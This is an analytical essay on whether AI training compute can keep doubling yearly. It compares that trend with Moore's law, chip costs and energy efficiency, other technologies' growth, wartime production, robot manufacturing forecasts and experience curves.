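OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Where possible, it counted the operations in a model's design and multiplied by the amount of training. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, and assumed that the chips usually ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

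Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI aimed only to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three, but over so much growth, errors of that size affect the doubling time far less than the choice of systems and dates does. If the true increase had been three times larger or smaller, the doubling time would have been 3.1 or 3.7 months.

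OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, but it did. A doubling every 3.4 months would have raised training compute more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, but GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Alex Lyzhov pointed this out in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled.

AlphaGo Zero explains much of the disagreement. Because it used far more compute than other models of its time, growth looks very fast in OpenAI's analysis, which ended soon after it, and very slow in Lyzhov's, which began with it.

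Earlier studies used few systems and assumed a single trend. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and treated very large models as a separate group, beginning with the original AlphaGo in late 2015. They found that compute for most models kept doubling every five to six months. Compute for the very large models started at a much higher level and doubled about every ten months.

Dividing the models into groups explained both earlier findings, but the division was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers chose the large-scale models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that fitted the choice. With only 16 large models, the 90% range for their doubling time was about 8 to 17 months, and the researchers acknowledged that the apparent slowdown could be noise.

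Epoch AI studied the question again in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. This time it included every model that was among the ten largest when it came out, instead of sorting models by size. A top ten depends less on a single unusual model than a series of record-holders, in which AlphaGo Zero would have held the record for years and excluded every smaller model released in that time. The growth rates stayed relatively stable when Epoch AI varied the group from the single largest model to the top 20.

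The two largest AlphaGo systems still affected the growth rate for the top ten, which after 2018 was 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times without them. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which was unusual for AI models at the time. That choice is reasonable, but it raises the estimate. Epoch AI reported both rates, as analysts should when they drop outliers.

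The choice of starting point also affects the measured growth rate for language models. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable AI models overall, because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. After the largest language models caught up in about 2020, their compute grew by a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI as a whole may have gone through a similar phase between 2010 and 2018. Early experiments used only a small part of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

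A shorter period excludes such old history but leaves less data. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8. That range corresponds to doubling times of about 3 to 21 months.

Epoch AI also tested its preferred growth rate of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the projection was 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The test was not fully independent, because the data behind the rate included GPT-4. With only the data available before GPT-3, the growth rate could have been from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the group of models. Those rates give projections for GPT-4 that differ by a factor of more than eight.

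Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold annual growth has a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. It covers language models that were among the five largest at release, and it depends on what developers disclose. In spring 2026 the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached that size around the start of 2025, about half a year before Grok 4 came out. Developers may have trained larger models since Grok 4 without disclosing the compute used.

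Even if the estimate is right, neither training compute nor a leading company's total compute can grow faster than the world's stock of computing power indefinitely. At current rates, the share of the world's compute used by the largest training run would double about every 13 months.

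## Comparing with transistor counts and Moore's law

The chip industry is the best-documented case of a yearly doubling that lasted and then slowed. The number of components on the most advanced chips doubled roughly every year from 1959 to 1975, and roughly every two years after that. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, forecast both rates, and his reasons help in judging claim A.

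### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past a certain number, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975.

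Moore's trend line ran through just five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that it began with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a chip of about 60 components in Fairchild's laboratory. That is six doublings in six years. He extended the line by ten more doublings, to about 65,000 components, and checked that this was physically possible. With the manufacturing precision of 1965, a square inch of silicon could hold 250,000 components, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

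By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, only one doubling short of Moore's forecast. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law*, gives a slower pace of one doubling every 17 months between 1965 and 1975, or about 130-fold growth over the decade, compared with about 500-fold for Intel's chip. The difference may come from which chips each account includes, since Intel's chip was a new kind of memory that soon failed.

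Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three factors. Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total increase.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Total factor | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 1.21× | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32× | 1.24× | 31% |
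| "Device and circuit cleverness" | about 100× | 1.33× | 42% |
| All three | about 65,000× | 2× | 100% |

"Cleverness" meant using up the empty space between components. Intel's new memory chips, called charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had almost no empty space left, and Moore guessed that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. At 1.33× a year, that would take just under five years, so he expected yearly doubling to end by about 1980. All growth would then have to come from larger chips and finer lines, which together had contributed about 1.5× a year. That is a doubling every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years.

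Moore was right about the new pace, but the slowdown began at once, earlier than he had forecast. He later wrote, "I knew too much," because he had seen larger CCD memory chips in development at Intel's laboratory. Intel gave up on CCD memories because stray particles from their own packaging made them lose data. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) notes that the 64-kilobit memory chip, due in 1976 on the old trend, went on sale in 1979. If components doubled every two years from 1975, a forecast that assumed yearly doubling until 1980 would have been too high by a factor of 5.7 for that year.

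Growth in component counts slowed because one of the three factors behind it stopped contributing while the other two continued. A trend line fitted to the total counts would not have shown this in advance.

Chipmakers also partly set the two-year pace themselves. For many years they introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years, each with twice the density of the last. According to Moore, once companies recognised the pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of competitors.

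### Four ways to count transistors

People now use "Moore's law" for several quantities. Our World in Data, for example, describes a chart of transistors per chip as showing "transistor density". In Moore's 1975 figures, the number per chip grew 20 times as much as density because chip area also increased 20-fold. The table gives doubling times for four measures, most of which we calculated from published totals or annual rates.

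| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years (1971 to 2020) | About 2 years for Nvidia's largest chips, but about 4 years per die |
| Density (transistors per unit of area) | 2.2 years (1994 to 2002) | 2.4 years (2005 to 2015), much slower by 2026 |
| Transistors per dollar | 19 months (1968 to 2002) | 3.6 years (2005 to 2015), little or no growth by 2025 |
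| Transistors made per year | 15 months (1968 to 2002) | About 17 months (2003 to 2014) |

The transistor count per chip has followed Moore's law most closely. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years from there gives 54 billion in 2020, and TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* notes that Nvidia's A100 reached that count that year. In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore attributed the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was describing processor performance.

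Nvidia's Blackwell, on sale since late 2024, has 208 billion transistors, which keeps the count on trend. But they are split between two dies, each about 800 square millimetres according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025). Each die has about 104 billion transistors, less than twice as many as the A100. Memory chips fell behind the trend earlier. Transistor counts for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, grew by about 45% a year until the early 2000s and then by about 20%, according to Design & Reuse's *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020).

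Density depends only on how small and tightly packed the transistors are. *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates it from the spacing of wires and transistors, and finds that it doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. IEEE Spectrum reported that the area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year in the decade to 2015, which means density doubled about every 2.4 years. Growth looks less steady over a longer period. *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2021) finds that the density of Intel's processors from 1959 to 2013 is consistent with two successive S-shaped bursts of growth. In January 2026, Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power use and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl", even as demand for chips reached a record.

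Chipmakers used to make transistors cheaper by fitting more of them onto each square centimetre of finished silicon while keeping the cost of that area roughly constant. They held the cost down with larger wafers (the silicon discs from which they cut chips), fewer defects and faster machines. Lithography tools, which print the circuits, cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast, according to IEEE Spectrum. In the decade to 2015, however, the cost per unit of area rose by about 10% a year. The area per transistor shrank by 25% a year, so the cost of a transistor still fell, but only by about 17% a year.

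Sources disagree on whether the cost per transistor has fallen since. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) shows it levelling off from about 2012. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google found that it stopped falling with the 28-nanometre process, which entered mass production around that time. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions that result. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that costs are now rising. In its model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make with N5, which the chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2020, and about $11 with the newer A16. The model is the consultancy's own, and its A16 estimates range from the high single digits to the low teens. All of these estimates are far from the old trend, in which the cost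 halved every 19 months.

The number of transistors made per year is the measure most like claim A. According to Moore, it grew 300-million-fold in 35 years, which is a doubling every 15 months. It grew faster for part of the 1970s, when the industry made more transistors each year than had existed at the start of the year, so the world's stock more than doubled annually, as claim A requires of AI compute. The 35-year trend is slower than claim A, giving about 260-fold growth in ten years instead of 1,024-fold. Growth continued for at least another decade. Motherboard's *When transistors cost a buck apiece* cites an estimate of 250 billion billion transistors for 2014, about 250 times the annual output that Moore gave in 2003.

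Experts found this total much harder to forecast than the quality of chips. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits built from transistors) a year. Another panellist predicted 250,000 gates per wafer, and a third predicted a cost of $10 per wafer. Together, the three forecasts implied that the industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. Moore had thought Haggerty the most perceptive of the three, but Haggerty's forecast proved far too low, while the other two came close after adjustment for inflation and wafer size. As transistors became cheaper, people found many more uses for them.

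### How much of AI's growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI calculates the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the total performance of all those sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures each chip's performance as its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip scores no higher for doing twice as many operations at half the precision.

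On this measure, the growth of 1.49× a year since 2023 is slightly slower than that of transistors per dollar, which grew about 1.54× a year between 1968 and 2002. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which also works out to growth of 1.49× a year over the nine years.

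The total computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year, faster than the 1.49× from better chips alone, because buyers also spend more. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better chips for 44%.

The 2.5 rate starts in 2024 and the 1.49 rate starts in 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly data allow the same calculation for single years, and the results are shown here next to Moore's figures for transistors.

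| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in output per dollar | Growth in output | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, recent trends (per year) | 1.7× | 1.49× | 2.5× | 56% |
| AI chips, 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 85% |
| AI chips, 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 43% |
| Transistors, 1968 to 2002 (per year) | 1.13× | 1.54× | 1.75× | 22% |

The share from spending varies widely because most of the gain in performance per dollar came with the switch to Blackwell. Even the 56% is uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth in performance per dollar (1.36× to 1.66×) puts the share from spending between 45% and 66%.

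Even the lowest of these shares is about twice the share for transistors. The chip industry's revenue grew only 80-fold in 35 years, while its output grew 300-million-fold. Spending on AI chips grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, from $39 billion to $196 billion. The transistor record therefore shows that cheaper hardware can sustain fast growth in output for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that rising budgets can do the same.

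The split is arithmetic and doesn't show what would have happened if either factor had been absent. Better chips attract spending, as cheaper transistors did, and that spending pays for designing better chips. If AI chips had stopped improving in 2023, buyers would probably have spent less on them.

### Whether AI chips can keep improving at this pace

Even if transistors are no longer getting cheaper, performance per dollar is still growing by half each year, partly because making the transistors is a small part of a chip's price. Blackwell's process belongs to the same family as N5, so at $5.40 per billion its 208 billion transistors would cost about $1,100. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of the older H100 at $26,000. The price also covers memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit, so a better design can easily make up for more expensive transistors. Since 2016, for example, Nvidia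 has added circuits specifically for AI arithmetic, which the P100 lacked.

These gains resemble Moore's "cleverness", and some, such as lower profit margins, can happen only once. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partner, without the large margin Nvidia charges. Even if every buyer could get that performance per dollar, the gain would equal only 2.3 years of growth at the current rate.

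The 19-fold rise in spending calculated earlier for claim A assumes that performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year. If it grows more slowly, spending has to rise more than 19-fold to reach the same amount of compute.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in spending needed per year | Growth in spending over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66× a year | 1.20× | 6-fold |
| 1.49× a year | 1.34× | 19-fold |
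| 1.36× a year | 1.47× | 47-fold |
| 1.2× a year | 1.67× | 165-fold |
| None | 2× | 1,024-fold |

The first three rows cover the range of Epoch AI's estimate. The fourth shows what would happen if improvement in AI chips slowed to 20% a year, as growth in DRAM transistor counts did. Even a moderate slowdown in chip progress would make claim A much harder to satisfy. How long buyers can keep raising their spending is a separate question.

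### Computation per unit of energy

Energy efficiency slowed before cost did. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Power fell because chipmakers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, and power varies with the square of the voltage. Moore described supply voltages falling from 12 volts towards about 1 volt, which he suspected was the limit. That drop alone cuts power by a factor of about 144.

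The rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres. They began to leak current even when switched off, so engineers had to lower the voltage more slowly. *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (Koomey and Naffziger, 2015) reports that computing per unit of energy at peak output doubled every 2.7 years after 2000, a growth rate of 1.29× a year.

Performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers has grown slightly faster, at 1.34× a year, but still more slowly than performance per dollar. If new computing power grows 2.5× a year and performance per watt grows 1.34×, the electricity that each year's new chips need grows about 1.9× a year, faster than the 1.7× growth in spending on them.

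### Smil's objection

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, argues that Moore's law has given people false expectations of technical progress in general. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he compares chips with the technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport.

| Technology | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% |
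| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881 to 2014 | 2.6% |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973 to 2014 | 2.5% |
| Energy needed to make steel | 1950 to 2010 | 1.7% (decrease) |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900 to 1958 | 5.6% |

Smil puts the growth rate for chips at 46% a year, compounded continuously, which means doubling every 18 months, or annual growth of 59%. Travel speed, by contrast, has barely risen since 1958. Smil later found an exception to the generally slow growth of other technologies. *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (Smil, 2022) argues that the destructive power of explosives has grown even faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

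All the figures in the table measure quality, not quantity, so the matching figure for AI is the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. By that measure, Smil is right that chips are exceptional. But more than half of the recent growth in AI compute comes from buying more chips, which doesn't require any technology to improve. A country can double its number of power stations without making any of them more efficient. Slow technical progress elsewhere therefore doesn't refute claims A and B, both of which are about the amount of equipment.

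Smil's objection applies more strongly to the rest of the data centre. Chips need buildings, cooling, transformers and power stations, which improve at rates more like those in his table. If the cost of this equipment per watt stays constant, its cost per unit of computing power still falls by 25% a year, because better chips let each watt support 1.34 times as much computing as the year before. The cost of chips per unit of computing power falls faster, by 33% a year. After ten years at these rates, each dollar spent on chips would require 2.9 times as much spending on buildings and power as it does today.

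## Comparing with other technologies and wartime production

Technologies that improve as slowly as those in Smil's table can still grow quickly in number. During the Second World War, American factories increased their tank output several-fold a year, while the tanks themselves improved less. The useful precedents for claim A are therefore other totals that have doubled every year, and how long they did so.

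### Choosing a comparison

As with Moore's law, comparisons should match totals with totals and prices with prices. They should also match similar stages of growth, which is harder. In a 2024 report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI compared the growth of AI training compute, about 4× a year, with the peak growth rates of three other technologies.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over the period |
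|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980 to 1987 | 2× | 12 months | 128-fold |
| Solar capacity installation | 2001 to 2010 | 1.5× | about 20 months | 38-fold |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008 to 2015 | 3.3× | 7 months | about 4,300-fold |

AI training compute grew faster than all three, but that figure covers the largest single training runs, while the other rows measure totals. The comparable total for AI is the world's stock of computing power, which grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Genome sequencing grew faster than that stock is growing now.

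The row for phones counts devices, so its closest match is the number of dies Nvidia sold. That number grew 1.8-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025, slightly slower than phones grew in the 1980s.

Epoch AI deliberately used other technologies' peak growth rates, which makes the comparison stricter. If AI outpaces those technologies even in their best years, it is growing unusually fast. But peak rates by definition don't last, so using the table to support claim A is misleading.

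### After the steepest years

The seven-month doubling time for sequencing comes from *Big Data* (Stephens, Lee and colleagues, 2015), which estimated how much DNA the world's laboratories had sequenced over the previous decade. The paper also projected sequencing capacity to 2025 under three doubling times: the historical seven months, the 12 months that Illumina, the main maker of sequencing machines, expected, and the 18 months the paper associated with Moore's law. Over ten years, capacity would grow about 1,400 times as much at the fastest rate as at the slowest.

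Growth was already slowing in the main public archives of sequence data. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report by those archives, gave a doubling time of 20.6 months for their raw sequence data in October 2015. That is growth of 1.5× a year, less than half the rate in the table. The archives held only a small part of all the data produced, so total growth may have slowed less.

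Growth in solar capacity slowed less sharply. The world had about 40 gigawatts in 2010 and roughly 2,000 in 2024, a 50-fold increase. Capacity doubled about every 30 months over that period, compared with every 20 months in the decade before 2010.

Worldwide sales of electric cars doubled in a single year, from about 3 million in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2021. They then grew by an average of 37% a year, doubling every 26 months, to reach about 17 million in 2024. By then more than one new car in five was electric, so sales could double only about twice more unless people bought more cars overall.

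Phone ownership had a similar ceiling, since ten doublings from one owner per thousand people would give everyone a phone. AI compute has no obvious equivalent, because one person can use any amount of it. Budgets, electricity or factories are more likely to limit its growth, and those limits are harder to predict than the number of people or cars.

Of these technologies, sequencing is the closest parallel to AI compute, because its output also grew through both better machines and more spending. *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution* reports that sequencing costs fell 10,000-fold between 2004 and 2014, or 2.5-fold a year. If output grew 3.3× a year, spending needed to grow only about 1.3× a year. Spending then accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the 22% for transistors and well below the 56% for AI chips. This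 split is rough because the periods don't match exactly. Still, sequencing, like transistors, provides little evidence of how long buyers can keep raising their budgets.

### Wartime production

Wars show how production grows when money is suddenly no obstacle. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a demand shock forced manufacturers to expand quickly, and compares annual production growth before and after each shock. The doubling times here follow from the paper's multipliers.

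| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
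| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

Three of the six cases had doubling times of less than a year, and all three are American. *Engines of Power* (2021) notes that the United States built more than 250,000 planes during the war, more than Britain and Germany combined. Production grew for years, then collapsed as soon as demand disappeared.

These are growth rates of production, but the stock of planes or tanks soon grows quickly too, ignoring losses in battle. Growth was fast partly because production started low. Synthetic rubber began near zero, and the industry took four years to build even with government money and wartime urgency. US tank production was already growing 2.57× a year before the shock, which suggests that it too started from very little.

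The wartime cases support claim A better than claim B. Car factories switched to making military vehicles, so the buildings, machine tools, steel and trained workers already existed. The economy that supplied them grew much more slowly, and real US output did not quite double between 1939 and 1944, even though factories were idle and millions of people were unemployed at the start. Output of a single product can double every few months if it takes resources from the rest of the economy, but an industry that has to copy itself has no outside resources to use.

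AI chips fall between these cases. Their production can still grow by diverting factory space, engineers and electricity from other uses, as tank production did, but after each doubling there is less left to divert.

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière used the wartime cases to ask how quickly robots could spread if they suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that human engineers and workers would run the expansion, and set aside the possibility of robots building robots. They started from 2025 production levels and the trend since 2022.

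| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The figure for humanoids shows why growth from a tiny base can mislead. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand takes little more than some extra workshops. Most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Extending the trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids, but Denain and Rivière think the current growth is probably anomalous. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers use them for inspection and security and Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics's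 prices by over 90%.

Robotic arms are a mature market. Manufacturers already made close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, and production now takes eight years to double. But a mature market can start growing quickly again. After a long plateau, production of robotic arms did so in the 2010s, when Chinese factories began buying them.

To estimate the effect of a demand shock, the study divides each wartime growth multiplier by the one before it. The most comparable cases give ratios from 1.4 (Soviet tanks) to 2.2 (US fighter planes). Synthetic rubber, at 4.65, and drones, at 1.2, fall outside this range. Multiplying today's robot growth by these ratios gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the established types. For robotic arms, which are growing most slowly, we calculate 10 to 20 months using the same ratios.

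Past growth rates don't show what would limit production, so Denain and Rivière also examined factories and parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months to build with unlimited money, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, building one takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Until the first new factories open, output can't rise far above its current trend.

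The number of factories looks manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 output, would take around 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The plants would need 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Parts are a tighter limit. Most are plentiful: the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The study's reference design needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nothing else used these gears.

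That ceiling is about 31 times the 2025 output, or five doublings. At the current pace, humanoid production would reach it in two and a half years. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers, in which case production would reach the limit sooner.

Reducer makers can expand too. Reducers can be made without clean rooms and need only micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. They then estimated annual production at the end of 2030 if such a shock came at the end of 2027.

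| Type of robot | Based on past demand shocks | Clearly achievable given factories and parts | Plausible given factories and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million (a range shared with wheeled robots) | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Looking at factories and parts lowers the estimates for humanoids and quadrupeds several-fold. A forecast based only on wartime growth rates would leave out the year or so spent building capacity before output rises.

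The study's forecast is about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Even the cautious estimates of 1.5 to 3 million a year three years later would mean doubling every 9 to 12 months, and the plausible range would mean doubling every 6 to 8 months. Yearly doubling of a complex machine's production therefore looks feasible for several years, provided that production starts small and the rest of the economy supplies the parts.

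### The falling price of AI performance

The most dramatic rate of change in recent discussions of AI is a fall in price. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, the report identifies the cheapest model that could reach it at different dates. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which leaves about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall.

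Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that AI is getting cheaper "six times faster than compute", four times faster than DNA sequencing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity did in the century to 1973.

If "six times faster" compares annual multipliers, compute became 13/6, or 2.2, times cheaper each year. If it compares logarithmic rates, the rate for compute was ln 13 / 6 = 0.43, which means compute became 1.5 times cheaper each year. The second reading fits the earlier figures for growth in performance per dollar, which were 1.49× a year for AI chips (Epoch AI's estimate) and 1.54× for transistors.

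Comparing logarithmic rates is sensible because a technology with six times the logarithmic rate halves its price in a sixth of the time. The rounded "times faster" comparisons convert directly into halving times, which are easier to picture.

| Technology | Price fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of AI performance | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
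| Compute | 1.5-fold | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15-fold | 4.9 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 1.05-fold | about 15 years |

The size of AI's lead depends on the years used for each technology. Using the 10,000-fold fall in sequencing costs between 2004 and 2014, AI is only 2.8 times faster than sequencing, rather than four. *Data compression for sequencing data* gives a fall from about $30 million to $10,000 per genome in the first decade of the century, which makes AI about 3.2 times faster. For compute, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI is about 4.5 times faster than that. AI is faster in every comparison, but its record covers five years at most, and the evidence from before 2023 is coarser. Comparing it with a century of electricity therefore compares AI's early years with electricity's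 whole history.

The measured fall in cost also depends on the example chosen. Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. The cost fell 725-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

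Prices also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. At first, they drop 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, they drop 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, which is still faster than sequencing costs fell in their best decade. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early drop is steeper because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive.

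Two readers of the summary raised objections that can't be resolved with the figures. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another reader argued that finished work also requires retries, checking and human approval, and that its cost has probably fallen much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

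The main problem for claim A is that most of this trend does not come from hardware. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× each year, hardware explains about 16% of the 13-fold fall in price on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better models, more efficient software and changes in profit margins. The price can therefore halve every three months while the stock of hardware takes three times as long to double.

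### Experience curves

Hardware prices affect claim A because the faster they fall, the less money each doubling of compute takes. The forecast depends heavily on whether prices fall with time or with the amount of hardware produced.

Under an experience curve, or Wright's law, the cost of a unit depends on cumulative production x:

cost = B · x^(−w)

B is a constant, and the exponent w sets how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The rule began with aircraft, but it fits many products, including Ford's Model T, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The rival idea is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls at a steady rate m over time, however much anyone produces:

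cost = B · e^(−mt)

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. It fitted each rule to the data before a certain date and compared the rule's forecasts with later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

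Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g while cost falls at a rate m, cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. The data then fit both laws equally well and cannot show whether time or production lowered the cost.

With AI chips, for example, the cost of computing power fell at a rate of m = ln 1.49 = 0.40 a year between 2023 and 2025. The total sold to date grew 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025, so g = ln 3.3 = 1.19. This gives w = m/g = 0.33, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 21%.

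Now suppose growth slows to one doubling a year, the minimum for claim A. If cost depends only on time, performance per dollar still rises 1.49× a year, and annual spending has to grow 19-fold over ten years, as calculated earlier. If cost depends on cumulative production, performance per dollar rises only 1.26× a year because production doubles less often, so spending has to grow about 1.6× a year, or roughly 100-fold over the decade.

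The true figure could lie outside this range because chip prices include profit margins and AI chips benefit from what the wider chip industry learns. Still, the example shows that slower growth in production may slow the fall in prices. Forecasters miss this effect if they project price and quantity separately.

Studies of experience curves also guard against considering only the technologies that improved fastest. People who compare AI with other technologies tend to choose chips, batteries and genome sequencing, all of which got cheaper unusually fast. Nagy and colleagues included beer, refined sugar and aluminium. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at rates that depend on the technology.

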